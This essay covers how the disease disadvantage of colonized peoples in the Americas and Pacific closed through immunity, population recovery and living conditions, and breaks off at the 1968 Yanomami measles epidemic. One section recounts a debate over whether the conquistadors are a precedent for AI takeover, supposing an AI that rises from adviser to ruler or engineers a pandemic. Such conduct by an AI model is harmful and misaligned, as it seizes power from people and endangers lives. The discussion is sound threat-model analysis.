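# How the disease disadvantage of colonized peoples closed, and what that implies for human vulnerability to AI

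## The disease disadvantage in colonial conquest and the question it raises about AI

European colonizers carried smallpox, measles, influenza and other infections to the Americas after 1492, and later to the Pacific islands. The peoples they colonized died of these diseases at far higher rates than the colonizers did, a difference called the disease disadvantage. The disadvantage shrank over several centuries as survivors gained immunity, doctors and officials brought inoculation and later vaccination, and living conditions changed. Historians still disagree about how much each contributed.

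Since 2020, writers have also used this history to debate artificial intelligence. Some take the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as evidence that a small force with a modest advantage can seize control of a far larger society, and they ask whether an AI system could do the same. Others answer that the conquests succeeded because of disease. If they are right, a human vulnerability to AI might be temporary, as the advantage from disease was.

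The losses were enormous, though nobody knows them exactly. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that Native American numbers fell by 75 to 95 percent after contact, through killings and poor living conditions as well as epidemics. *Virgin Soils Revisited* (Jones, 2003) gives a decline in Hawaii from possibly 800,000 people in 1778 to 40,000 in 1885. A Gresham College lecture puts the toll of one epidemic in a population without immunity at 20, 30 or maybe even 50 percent.

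### Why the diseases came from Eurasia

Smallpox, measles and influenza are crowd diseases. Each spreads quickly and either kills people or leaves them immune, at least to that strain, so it needs a large, dense population to keep spreading. Eurasia had such populations early, along with the animals from which many of the germs came. According to Collen and colleagues, the ancestors of Europeans took up farming and herding between about 13,000 and 8,000 years ago and lived close to their livestock. Measles and mumps most likely evolved from infections of cattle, and influenza from infections of birds and pigs. Towns then brought crowding, waste and dirty water, and trade along the Silk Road probably carried germs between regions.

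People in the Americas domesticated fewer animals, chiefly guinea pigs and the camelids (llamas and their relatives), and researchers know of no major human disease that came from either. *The prevention and eradication of smallpox* explains that the ancestors of the first Americans crossed the Bering Strait before smallpox emerged in humans, so they did not bring it with them. Skeletons show a good deal of disease in the Americas before Columbus. But Jones lists infections that Native Americans seem to have escaped, including smallpox, measles, influenza, bubonic plague, diphtheria, typhus, cholera, scarlet fever, whooping cough and malaria.

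Smallpox and measles were endemic in much of Europe, meaning that they circulated constantly, and most people caught them in childhood. A Spanish soldier who landed in Mexico had very likely survived both, but the indigenous people he met had never been exposed to either. When a disease reaches a population for the first time, adults fall ill at the same time as children, few people remain well enough to nurse the sick or tend the crops, and hunger adds to the deaths.

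The standard name for this situation is a virgin-soil epidemic, which the American historian Alfred Crosby defined in 1976 as one that strikes a population that has had no previous contact with the disease and is therefore "immunologically almost defenseless". The phrase had already appeared in the title of a 1970 paper on measles in the Amazon, but Crosby's article made it a general explanation of what happened to colonized peoples. Crosby himself gave much weight to environment and behaviour, and Jones disputes how much the definition's link between no previous contact and defenselessness can explain. The definition applies whenever no living member of the population has been exposed to the disease, so an isolated island could become virgin soil again after the last survivors of a measles epidemic died of old age.

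### Acquired immunity and inherited resistance

The claim that Native Americans had "no immunity" conflates two kinds of protection that work differently and, more importantly here, spread at very different speeds.

Acquired immunity is the protection a person gains by surviving an infection or through vaccination. The body produces millions of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, and shuffles genes at random in each so that each carries a different receptor. Together, these receptors can recognize nearly any germ. The body responds slowly to a new germ, which is why a first infection is dangerous. When it meets the same germ again, it responds much faster and may prevent illness altogether. Jones stresses that every healthy human being has this ability, and that people differ in their history of exposure. He also stresses that parents do not pass acquired immunity on to their children.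 A mother's antibodies reach her child through the placenta and breast milk, but they soon disappear, and the child of two smallpox survivors is then as susceptible as they once were.

Inherited resistance is a genetic trait that lowers the risk of death from a disease. Some people are born with receptors that respond more strongly to a common germ, or with molecules that display fragments of the germ more effectively to the immune system. Parents can pass these traits to their children, so where a disease kills often enough, carriers leave more descendants and the trait spreads by selection over many generations.

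Europeans' advantage over Native Americans in acquired immunity is well established, but whether they also had much more inherited resistance remains unsettled. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* describes two genetic hypotheses and reports little consensus. One is that the small groups that peopled the Americas left their descendants with little genetic variety, so a germ that could defeat one person's defences could defeat most people's. The other is that Old World epidemics had selected for resistant variants, while the Americas had undergone no such selection. The European record counts against a large inherited advantage. According to Collen and colleagues, smallpox and measles still devastated Europe after many centuries of exposure, with an estimated mortality rate of 30 percent, until vaccines arrived. The Gresham College lecture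 also lists nineteenth-century Iceland among the non-immune populations that measles struck, and Icelanders were of European descent.

### The herd immunity threshold

Acquired immunity protects a community as well as the person who has it, because an immune person usually does not pass on the infection. How many immune people a community needs depends on how contagious the disease is. The usual measure of contagiousness is the basic reproduction number, R0, which *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* defines as the average number of people a single case infects in a fully susceptible population, without any intervention.

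The threshold follows in two steps, which *Population Immunity and Polio Eradication* sets out. Suppose each case would infect R0 people if nobody were immune. The number of cases then holds steady if all but one of those R0 people are immune, since each case now produces exactly one more. The immune share at that point is (R0 − 1)/R0, which gives

herd immunity threshold = 1 − 1/R0

Above that share each case produces fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies out.

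Estimates of R0 for smallpox vary. *Protecting the Herd*, a paper on mass vaccination, uses 4.9, which gives a herd immunity threshold of about 80 percent (1 − 1/4.9). *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* uses 6.87, which puts the threshold at about 85 percent. An epidemic can keep growing even when most people are immune. With an R0 of 4.9 and 60 percent of people immune, each case still infects nearly two others (4.9 × 0.4).

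In a virgin-soil epidemic the immune share starts at zero. At an R0 of 4.9, one case leads to about 5 new ones, then 24, then 118, then 576, until the disease runs short of people to infect. The survivors are immune, so the community ends the outbreak far above the threshold, but children born later are not immune. Suppose there are 100 immune survivors and, for simplicity, none of them die. Once they have had 25 children, the immune share is down to 100 in 125, or 80 percent, and smallpox can spread again. (At the higher R0 of 6.87 it takes about 17 children.) These figures are rough, because the formula also assumes that everybody mixes with everybody else, which people in scattered villages do not. They do show that acquired immunity could not protect a people from smallpox permanently, though exposure could change who fell ill in the next outbreak, from nearly everyone to mainly the young.

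### How the conquests became a precedent for AI takeover

The argument about AI began with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He had heard colleagues say that nothing could take over the world unless it first had more power than the rest of the world combined. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) offered three counterexamples to this view.

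Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer an empire of several million. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, lost control of the capital, Tenochtitlán, in an uprising in 1520, and captured it in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor at a meeting and ruled through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from states that were much richer than Portugal and sometimes had more cannon than he did.

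Kokotajlo credited these successes to somewhat better technology and to better strategy and diplomacy. He thought the conquerors had the edge in strategy and diplomacy because they had learned from earlier expeditions, while the people they attacked had no such record to learn from. He concluded that people tend to underestimate how plausible it is that a small AI could take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances. It would not need miraculous weapons, and it might begin as an adviser to one human faction and end as the effective ruler. He admitted that he was no historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

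Matthew Barnett, one of several readers who objected, replied that the post had left out the main cause. On his reading of the historians, Old World diseases destroyed the American empires, and technology and strategy had little to do with it. A few years before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which led to a war over the succession. In Mexico, smallpox had wrecked the Aztec chain of command before the last siege. Barnett added that in Africa, where Europeans were the ones at a disease disadvantage, they failed to conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century. He argued that if disease was the main cause, the conquests are little evidence of what modest strategic advantages can achieve, and the parallel to worry about would be an AI that engineers a pandemic.

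Kokotajlo gave two answers. The first was that Afonso had won without the help of any plague, though Barnett thought this case too different because Afonso had mostly taken trading ports. The second granted, for the sake of argument, that disease had cut the strength of the American empires by 90 percent. Cortés faced a population about 10,000 times the size of his force, so a 90 percent cut would still have left one 1,000 times the size, and his victory would still need another explanation.

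Another reader then described the disagreement more precisely, and both men accepted the description. Kokotajlo assumed that a society that loses 90 percent of its people loses roughly 90 percent of its power. Barnett thought that such a society can no longer coordinate, and so loses about 99.9 percent of its power. If Barnett's figure is right, the odds against Cortés shrink from 10,000 to one to about ten to one, and a victory at those odds would be a weak precedent.

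Kokotajlo at first qualified his conclusion with the words "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He later withdrew the caveat, writing that he had since read three long history books and that his original claims were correct. Before reading one of them, a nineteenth-century history of both conquests, he posted forecasts in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, and he later scored them in the same post. He found that Cortés had ruled Mexico through the captive emperor for several months before smallpox arrived, and that the disease had also ravaged the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies. He judged that Cortés would have had more than a 10 percent chance of success without the epidemic, and possibly more than 50. A reader objected that such an old book was a poor guide and recommended modern historians.

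The chronology is the strongest part of Kokotajlo's case, but it only partly supports him. Cortés first gained control without help from disease, but he lost it and regained it only after the epidemic. In Peru the chronology favours Barnett because, as Jones notes, smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. The severity of the Mexican epidemic is also disputed. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* describes the historian Brooks's claim that the smallpox of 1520 was a mild outbreak of the kind Europe knew, and that it killed far less than a third of the Aztec population. If Brooks were right, Barnett's argument about Mexico would fail. However, few accounts of the conquest describe so mild an epidemic, and Collen and colleagues treat the devastation of early colonial Mexico by epidemics as well described. The evidence suggests that disease helped the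 Spanish a great deal, more clearly in Peru than in Mexico, but that it does not explain Afonso's conquests at all.

### How long such an advantage lasts

Both men were arguing about how the conquerors won. What happened to their advantage afterwards is a separate question. Disease differs from steel or horses in this respect because exposure itself produces some of the protection. A window of vulnerability is the time between when a danger appears and when enough protection against it has spread. If AI systems gained an advantage over people that faded in a similar way, how long would the window last?

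For colonized peoples the answer depends on which of three dates one takes as the end.

- **The end of exceptional deaths:** the date at which exposure to the introduced diseases no longer kills colonized people at much higher rates than colonizers. This is when the disease disadvantage itself closes.
- **Population recovery:** the date at which a people regains its former numbers. It begins at the population low point, when numbers stop falling. War, hunger and low birth rates can delay that point long after the worst epidemics, and a high birth rate can bring it on while epidemics are still unusually deadly.
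- **The return of political power:** the date, if it ever comes, at which the people governs itself again. Neither immunity nor numbers guarantee it.

The last of these can become impossible very early. In the discussion under his forecasts, Kokotajlo proposed that a people has been conquered once it has no realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. The reader who had criticized his choice of book doubted that this moment came as early as the famous victories suggest. He pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro had overthrown young and unpopular empires with the help of local allies, and that most people in the region came under real Spanish control only much later. The disagreement matters for the length of the window. If a people could still drive the invaders out generations later, it had time to lose its disease disadvantage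 and use its recovered strength. But if that chance was gone within a few years, immunity came too late to affect who ruled. The result was lock-in, an outcome that persists after the advantage that produced it has gone.

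## The view that exposure closed the gap: immunity among survivors and population recovery

On one account, exposure closed the disease gap without anyone setting out to close it. Each epidemic left survivors who could not catch the disease again, so the next one had fewer people to infect. After several rounds, smallpox and measles became childhood illnesses, as they already were in Europe. Crosby's model of virgin-soil epidemics implied this sequence, with the heaviest losses soon after sustained contact and lighter ones later. If the account is right, how long people remained vulnerable depended mainly on how often the diseases came back.

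### How a returning epidemic becomes a childhood disease

Scholars have put more effort into counting the dead of each epidemic than into studying what happened between epidemics. Warren, Thornton and Miller objected to this in *American Indian Population Recovery Following Smallpox Epidemics* (1994), pointing out that births, deaths and migration changed Native American populations all the time. Births matter most here because every child is born susceptible.

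Suppose that everyone is immune when an epidemic ends, that R0 is 5, and that births replace 4 percent of the population each year. After t years the immune share is 0.96^t, so the susceptible share is

s = 1 − 0.96^t

With an R0 of 5, the disease can spread again once more than 20 percent (1/R0) of people are susceptible. The susceptible share is 18 percent after five years, 22 percent after six and 46 percent after fifteen. A trader who brought smallpox in the fourth year would not start an epidemic, but in the fifteenth year each early case would infect an average of 2.3 others.

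A standard formula gives the size of the new epidemic. If z is the share of susceptible people who catch the disease before it dies out, then

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × s × z)

The table applies this to a disease that kills 30 percent of those who catch it, about the rate Collen and colleagues give for smallpox in Europe.

| Years since the last epidemic | Susceptible share | Share of population infected | Share of population killed |
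|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier epidemic | 100% | 99% | 30% |
| 6 | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| 15 | 46% | 39% | 12% |
| 40 | 80% | 79% | 24% |

The disease is equally lethal in every row, and the toll changes only because the number of immune people changes. A community that has a smallpox outbreak every few years loses a few people each time, while one that goes forty years without an outbreak suffers something close to a second virgin-soil epidemic when the disease returns.

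The account predicts that exposure lowered the death rate of colonized peoples to about the colonizers' level. Smallpox remained dangerous even in exposed populations, since European children still died of it. Two further effects would help lower the death rate. Penman, Gupta and Shanks (2016) note in *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* that measles and smallpox are more severe in adults than in children. Also, when only the children are ill, the adults can look after them.

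A disease becomes endemic only where births supply new susceptible people fast enough to keep it going. In 1957 the statistician Maurice Bartlett compared measles records from 19 towns in England and Wales. Cities of more than about 250,000 people always had some cases. Towns of 10,000 to 250,000 had regular epidemics with gaps between them, and smaller places had measles only when somebody brought it in. A later comparison of 19 islands found a similar relation to population size, although density and outside connections also mattered. *Extreme mortality during a historical measles outbreak on Rotuma* (Cant, Shanks and colleagues, 2024) puts the minimum population for endemic measles at 300,000 to 500,000.

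Most colonized peoples were far smaller than that. Measles could become a childhood disease among them only if people traveled regularly between them and a larger population, which was often the colonial society.

### First and later epidemics on Pacific islands

The Pacific islands are a fairly good test case because they were small and isolated and the diseases came by ship. Penman and colleagues collected censuses from 1830 to 1930. Tahiti and Moorea, and the Marquesas, lost 20 to 70 percent of their people in a single event, then recovered slowly without another crash of that size. The data are sparse, with one series of counts per island.

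Measles killed more than a fifth of Fiji's indigenous population in four months of 1875. Later measles epidemics there killed a progressively smaller share of the people who caught the disease. Immunity among survivors cannot directly explain this decline, because it reduces the number of cases, not the danger of each one. More likely reasons are that patients were younger and more people were well enough to care for them.

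The best-recorded outbreak was on Rotuma, a remote Fijian island of about 2,400 people that had escaped the 1875 epidemic. Two people with measles landed on 29 January 1911, while the medical officer posted there to check arrivals for infection was away. Nearly 13 percent of the islanders died. American Samoa and Guam had measles outbreaks at about the same time but lost a smaller share of their people. Cant and colleagues think this may be because both had been exposed to measles before.

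The deaths on Rotuma came in two waves, the first from measles alone and the second from measles with severe diarrhoea. Measles weakens the immune system for some time after the rash has gone. Cant and colleagues fitted models of the epidemic with and without this effect. Without it, measles had to kill about 14 percent of those who caught it to account for the deaths. With it, the acute illness killed about 3 percent, and other infections caused many of the remaining deaths while people's immune systems were weakened. The data did not show whether those infections arrived with the measles or were already on the island.

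*A Recent Epidemic of Measles at Rotuma* (1913) reports that the epidemic killed mostly young children and adults aged 20 to 25, and affected people over 45 comparatively little. The island's late paramount chief had remembered measles spreading through Rotuma when he was a boy, but Cant and colleagues treat 1911 as the island's first experience of the disease. If the chief was right, people who had caught measles as children were still protected decades later, while everyone born since was fully susceptible. A second-hand memory is weak evidence, but an earlier outbreak would explain why older islanders were less affected.

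The history of influenza suggests that isolation mattered more than the time since first European contact. The pandemic of 1918–1920 missed Niue, New Guinea and the Marshall Islands. Penman and colleagues report that deadly influenza reached them decades later, from viruses that were not especially lethal elsewhere. In Samoa, influenza killed up to a fifth of the population in 1918, while most of the New Zealand soldiers who caught it there survived. Severe measles epidemics ended when air travel connected the most isolated islands to the rest of the world.

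### Whether survivors passed on resistance

Epidemics might also have closed the gap by spreading inherited resistance, but this would be slow. For example, if 10 percent of a people carry a trait that cuts their risk of death from 40 percent to 20 percent, and everyone catches the disease, the first epidemic kills 38 percent. Carriers then make up 13 percent of the survivors. If their children carry the trait in the same proportion and the disease returns after all the survivors have died, it kills 37 percent. After five such epidemics, 32 percent of people are carriers, and the next one still kills about 34 percent.

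Penman and colleagues compared the two explanations in a model of an island with 1,000 people. Three germs arrived together, then again 15 years later. Their R0 values were 1.5, 3.5 and 15, roughly those of dysentery, smallpox and measles. The researchers looked for model settings in which the first arrival killed 20 to 70 percent of the population within three months and the second killed no more than 5 percent.

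Penman and colleagues could produce this pattern in their model without any genetic change. If the danger of each infection stayed constant, the dysentery-like germ had to kill over 40 percent of those it infected, and the other two germs far fewer. If the danger fell as more of the population became immune, as it would when patients are younger or fewer people are ill at once, the pattern appeared with more realistic death rates, including about 30 percent for the smallpox-like germ. Genetic change could also produce the pattern, but in most versions only if the protective variants were already at particular frequencies, often high ones, before the germs arrived. Penman and colleagues thought it unlikely that this had happened on many separate islands. Their model shows that inherited resistance wasn't needed to produce the pattern, but it doesn't rule out that resistance played a part.

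By one estimate, smallpox would have needed about 680 years of sustained selection to bring one protective variant to a frequency of 10 percent in Europe. *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system* (Maravall-López, Truong and colleagues, 2026) traces immune selection in western Eurasia over 10,000 years. The Pacific islands, by contrast, made their transition within a few generations.

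Ancient DNA allows a more direct test because it shows which variants people carried before contact. *A time transect of exomes from a Native American population* (Lindo, Huerta-Sánchez and colleagues, 2016) compared the protein-coding genes of 25 people who lived around Prince Rupert Harbour in British Columbia more than a thousand years ago with those of 25 living Tsimshian, their descendants. One variant of HLA-DQA1, a gene that helps the immune system recognize germs, fell from 100 percent among the ancient people to 36 percent among the living.

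None of their 10,000 simulations without selection after contact produced so large a fall. When they made the variant harmful after contact, 26 percent of simulations produced a fall at least that large. They inferred that a variant which had helped against local germs may have become harmful once European diseases arrived. But they found no significant sign that selection had favoured any immune gene among the living Tsimshian, and they did not test whether the variant makes smallpox or measles worse.

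Collen and colleagues call the inference speculative, because chance alone can sharply change a variant's frequency in a small population. A population crash strengthens this effect, known as genetic drift. A more recent review, *Genetic insights into the peoples who shaped the American continent*, nevertheless repeats Lindo's interpretation with little reservation.

Studies from Mexico have the same difficulty:

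- **Chichén Itzá:** Barquera, Del Castillo-Chávez and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient genomes reveal insights into ritual life at Chichén Itzá*, compared 64 children buried there in the Maya period with 68 people from a nearby town today. A group of immune variants called HLA-DR4 had become more common. These variants give greater resistance to *Salmonella enterica*, a bacterium that researchers have found in a mass grave associated with the Mexican epidemic of 1545. Barquera and colleagues read the change as adaptation to introduced disease, but Collen and colleagues describe the strain as native to the region. If they are right, the change says little about resistance to European diseases.
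- **Southern Mexico:** Garcia, Arslanian and colleagues (2023), in *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity*, found signs of selection at immune genes in 33 living people. They compared them with East Asians and Europeans, so some of that selection could have happened before 1492.
- **Northern Mexico:** *Genome-Wide Selection Scans in Mexican Indigenous Populations* reports possible selection on two genes involved in the response to *Salmonella*, and suggests colonial epidemics as one source of the pressure.

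Acquired immunity and the shift of infection to childhood are much better candidates than genetic selection for explaining the fall in deaths. Deaths fell too fast for selection to explain much of the decline, and nobody has shown that survivors' descendants die less often of smallpox or measles because of a variant that spread after contact. Even so, epidemics on this scale probably left some genetic mark on the surviving populations.

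### Amazonian peoples after contact

Some peoples of the Amazon first met outsiders in the twentieth century, so researchers can follow them with censuses. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) used counts of 238 surviving societies in Brazil. Among 24 groups with a count at contact and at least one more within 20 years, numbers fell by an average of 43 percent. The population low point came on average 8.6 years after contact. Most surviving groups then grew by about 3 to 4 percent a year, among the fastest growth recorded in any human population.

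Some of that growth came from groups absorbing migrants or merging with others, rather than from births. The age of the survivors also helped populations grow. Epidemics tend to kill the very young and the old, so adults of childbearing age make up much of the surviving population.

The window was longer than the figure of 8.6 years suggests, because Hamilton and colleagues count from the first sustained peaceful contact. For 22 groups they also had population estimates from an average of 45 years before contact, and these averaged 5.5 times the population at contact. Much of the loss therefore happened before that point, from violence or from diseases that spread from one neighbouring group to the next. Combining the average declines before and after contact, which come from different sets of groups, gives a total fall of roughly 90 percent. At 3 to 4 percent annual growth, regaining the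 earlier numbers would take about 60 to 75 years after the low point.

The sample also leaves out the peoples who disappeared. About three quarters of Brazil's known indigenous societies went extinct after colonization, so a study of the remaining quarter cannot show how often a people recovers.

A second study measured epidemic deaths instead of population size. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, by Robert Walker, Lisa Sattenspiel and Kim Hill, covers 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The median epidemic killed 18 percent of the population and the worst killed 97 percent. Measles was the most common cause, followed by influenza and malaria.

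The researchers statistically separated two declines in the death rate. Among epidemics in the same calendar year, the death rate was about 3 percent lower for each additional year since contact, which halves it in about 22 years. Among epidemics the same number of years after contact, it was about 1.6 percent lower for each later calendar year, which halves it in about 43 years. Epidemics also became less frequent in the years after contact. Individual outbreaks varied widely around these trends. The often-quoted prediction of 1 percent mortality a century after contact goes slightly beyond the data, which end at 88 years.

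The exposure account predicts this fall with time since contact. But contact also brought missionaries, clinics, antibiotics and vaccines, and groups with longer contact usually had more of them. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill say they cannot separate the effect of immunity from that of health care.

Hill's own fieldwork suggests that care could greatly reduce deaths. When 25 Northern Ache were contacted in Paraguay in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists gave the sick food and antibiotics for pneumonia, and only one person died. A missionary family began caring for another Ache band of 35 people in 1979, and none of them died of contact diseases. Among the Yora of Peru, missionaries provided good care for up to six months and then went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks. These differences appeared within months, too soon for a new generation or much acquired immunity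 to explain them. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* likewise concludes that teams can keep deaths low if they provide medical treatment and food for long enough.

On the other side, Hamilton and colleagues found that populations did not grow significantly faster after the crash if contact came later, when medicine was better, or if they lived closer to roads and towns. But they warn that access to care is hard to measure this way, and they measured growth after a crash, not survival during an epidemic. The Amazonian studies are good evidence that exceptional mortality can fall within decades, but not that immunity was the reason. The recoveries on Tahiti and in the Marquesas support the exposure account better, because they began before antibiotics or a measles vaccine existed.

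### When the large populations stopped falling

The decline lasted much longer in the large populations of Mexico and the Andes. The historians Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah estimated that central Mexico had about 25 million people in 1518 and about 1 million in 1605. Numbers were lowest in the first half of the seventeenth century and then began to recover slowly.

Mexico's population before the conquest is much less certain than its later low point. Ángel Rosenblat estimated the pre-conquest population at about 4.5 million. The demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci accepts that the decline was severe but attributes more of it to forced labour and social disruption.

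Noble David Cook estimated that Peru's Indigenous population fell from about 9 million in 1520 to about 600,000 in 1620. Some historians place the low point later, after another great epidemic around 1720. *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America* (1985) describes the same general course in central and southern Mexico, the highlands of Central America and the Andes, with a sharp fall followed by a slow recovery that epidemics often interrupted.

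That article also cites the anthropologist Henry Dobyns, who proposed that the indigenous population of the Americas fell by a ratio of between 20 to 1 and 25 to 1 from conquest to its low point. Multiplying the low point by such a ratio gives an estimate of the original population, so any error in the ratio produces a proportional error in the estimate. *Counting the Dead* (Smith, 2019) recounts that the demographer Russell Thornton rejected Dobyns's high figures for what is now the continental United States because they rested on a Malthusian assumption about population growth. Thornton also rejected a much lower estimate because it assumed that no serious epidemics had arrived before regular contact with Europeans.

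Thornton himself estimated that the Native population fell from more than 5 million around 1492 to about 250,000 at the end of the nineteenth century. For the whole area north of Mexico, including Canada, he estimated a fall from more than 7 million to a low point of about 375,000 around 1900. Sources disagree even about the low point. *Native Americans and The Smallpox Epidemic*, a secondary account, gives 530,000 for 1900.

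The date of recovery depends on who counts as Native American. In the 2020 United States census, 3.7 million people gave American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race, fewer than Thornton's figure for 1492. Including people who also gave another race raises the total to 9.7 million, well above his figure. High birth rates and intermarriage contributed much of the increase. Native Americans died at higher rates than white Americans long after their numbers had begun to grow, so the population low point does not mark the end of the disease disadvantage.

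DNA provides a rough independent check on these dates. Geneticists estimate effective population size, the size of an idealized population that would show the same genetic variety, which is usually well below the number of people alive. In a southern Mexican sample, Garcia and colleagues found that it fell from a peak of about 94,000 before contact to a low of around 4,800 about 200 years ago. For the Tsimshian, Lindo and colleagues estimated a 57 percent reduction about 175 years ago, at the time of the great smallpox epidemics on that coast. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* gives an average reduction of 90 percent over the last 20 generations, ranging from 59 percent on the Pacific coast to over 99 percent in some Mexican groups. These figures confirm that the losses were severe, but they don't date precisely when a population stopped shrinking. The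 Mexican low point is about two centuries later than the written records suggest.

Population low points this late, and so many deadly epidemics long after the first, are hard to reconcile with the exposure account. Snipp, in *Smallpox epidemics among American Indians*, lists outbreaks from 1520 to 1899, with eight entries by 1663. The Desana of the Río Negro in the Amazon met the Portuguese in 1730, and *Measles epidemic (“romé”) among the Hitnü (Arauca, Colombia, 1964)* describes disastrous epidemics that recurred into the twentieth century. In Brazil, the Munduruku lost 93 percent of their population over the 81 years to 1956, according to *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*. *A genomic perspective on South American human history* concludes that mortality probably peaked well into the colonial period, not at first contact.

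Much of this is consistent with the view that exposure closed the gap. A continent's total population combines peoples who first met smallpox centuries apart, so it can keep falling while many of them are already recovering. Snipp's list covers different places, and an epidemic in Florida in 1655 gave no immunity to people on the Pacific coast. Small, isolated peoples could go so long between outbreaks that no immune survivors were left. Immunity also had to develop separately for each disease, because surviving smallpox gives no protection against measles.

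These replies work less well for central Mexico. It had one of the largest and densest populations in the Americas, so smallpox and measles should have become childhood diseases there sooner than almost anywhere else. Yet the population fell for about a century. A series of new diseases could explain part of that decline, but not why the recovery afterward was so slow. A population that grows by 3 percent a year, as many Amazonian groups did after contact, multiplies about nineteenfold in a century, and the indigenous population of central Mexico grew far less than that. Something other than a lack of immunity was keeping deaths high or births low, and hunger and forced labour are the obvious candidates.

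## The view that living conditions, not immunity, set the death toll

Several historians think the introduced diseases killed so many people because colonization had left them underfed, overworked, displaced or enslaved. On this view, hunger and forced labour explain far more than the slow recovery of central Mexico, and lack of immunity accounts for less of the death toll than most writers assume. If they are right, exposure alone could not close the disease disadvantage, which would last until living conditions changed.

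Jones set out this case in 2003. In *Beyond Germs* (2015), Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund gathered work by archaeologists, anthropologists and historians on other causes of the decline, including genocide, forced labour and displacement. None of these writers denies that the epidemics were terrible. Cameron and colleagues argue that war, enslavement and the loss of land caused some epidemics and made others deadlier. Their view is still the minority position. Collen and colleagues call the virgin-soil hypothesis the most widely accepted explanation. However, they define it as an "innate susceptibility" to the new diseases, which is a stronger claim than Crosby made in 1976.

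### What missing immunity leaves unexplained

Jones reviews the ways Native American immunity might have been weaker and finds most of the evidence thin. One study in India found that children with type A blood were seven times as likely as other children to catch smallpox and twice as likely to die of it. Jared Diamond, the author of *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, took this as proof that epidemics had shaped human genes. But nearly all Native Americans have type O blood, so on this evidence they should have been better protected than Europeans. The immunologist Francis Black found that isolated Amazonian peoples responded normally to measles and to vaccines against several other diseases. He suspected that their genetic similarity made them vulnerable, because measles may adapt to one patient's immune system and then do more harm to a genetically similar patient. Jones considers this plausible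 but unproven.

He accepts that a lack of acquired immunity made smallpox and measles worse. But people can catch pneumonia and most other bacterial diseases repeatedly, because surviving them gives little or no lasting protection. If pneumonia and diarrhoea caused most of the deaths, a childhood full of infections would have given Europeans only a modest advantage. Nobody knows whether they did, since these illnesses are much less visible in the records than smallpox.

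Losses also varied greatly among peoples who were equally new to the diseases. Jones cites a population loss of 98 percent on the Peruvian coast (a ratio of 58 to 1 between the populations before and after contact) but 71 percent in the highlands (3.4 to 1). He thinks social conditions are the most likely reason for such differences, because the peoples were genetically similar. But malaria, one of the introduced diseases, spreads best in warm lowlands, so the coast may have had more disease. Stephen Kunitz's comparison of the Navajo and the Hopi is more persuasive. They were neighbours and faced the same American settlers, but the Navajo fared better, which Kunitz attributes to a herding life that adapted more easily to the settlers' arrival.

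Europeans also died in large numbers when their living conditions were bad enough. In the English colony at Jamestown, Virginia, 80 percent of the colonists died between 1607 and 1625, and Jones cites work attributing these deaths to hunger, deficiency diseases and despair. Measles killed more than 20 percent of the soldiers who caught it in the American Civil War, and 40 percent during the siege of Paris in 1870–71. Measles is more severe in adults, so the soldiers' age may explain part of the toll, but their European ancestry clearly did not protect them.

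### How colonial conditions made diseases deadlier

The effect of hunger is the best understood. A lack of protein weakens the immune response, and a lack of vitamin A raises the death rate from measles. Infection also increases the body's need for food while reducing appetite. Villagers too ill to plant corn or join the autumn hunt would therefore be weaker when the next disease arrived.

Colonists made such failures more common by taking labour and land. The Spanish demanded food and work from the Pueblos, who were already suffering from drought. Spanish sheep ruined farmland in Mexico, and English livestock trampled Native crops in New England. But skeletons show that malnutrition was already widespread before contact, and life expectancy in Mesoamerican cities was only 21 to 26 years.

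In crowded conditions, each case infects more people. The Maya of Lamanai, which the Spanish colonized heavily, died at higher rates than those of the more isolated Tipu. The Jesuit missionary Hierosme Lalemant observed that deaths were highest where the missionaries were most welcome and had baptized the most people. The priests may have brought infections with them, but they also baptized people who were already dying, which would produce the same pattern.

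Enslavement combined several of these harms. Raiders removed people who would have grown food and nursed the sick, and moving the captives could spread infection to places it might not otherwise have reached. Historians have traced some smallpox outbreaks in Brazil to droughts in West Africa, with slave ships carrying the disease across the Atlantic.

Overwork and hunger also reduce births, and even a small yearly decline adds up. A population that shrinks by 2.3 percent a year loses 90 percent of its people in a century, and one that shrinks by 3 percent loses 95 percent. Cook and Borah's figures for central Mexico imply an average decline of about 3.6 percent a year. A persistent excess of deaths over births could produce such a fall without any single catastrophe. Witnesses described devastating epidemics, so the actual decline was not that smooth, but the arithmetic shows how much harm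 bad conditions could do between epidemics.

### The Yanomami measles epidemic of 1968

Medical teams have rarely been present at the start of a virgin-soil epidemic. One exception was the American geneticist James Neel's expedition to the Yanomami, who live on both sides of the border between Venezuela and Brazil. Blood samples from 1966–67 had shown that they lacked antibodies to measles. Neel was asking about vaccines by March 1967, and in December he learned that measles was approaching. He obtained vaccine within weeks and left for the field in January 1968.

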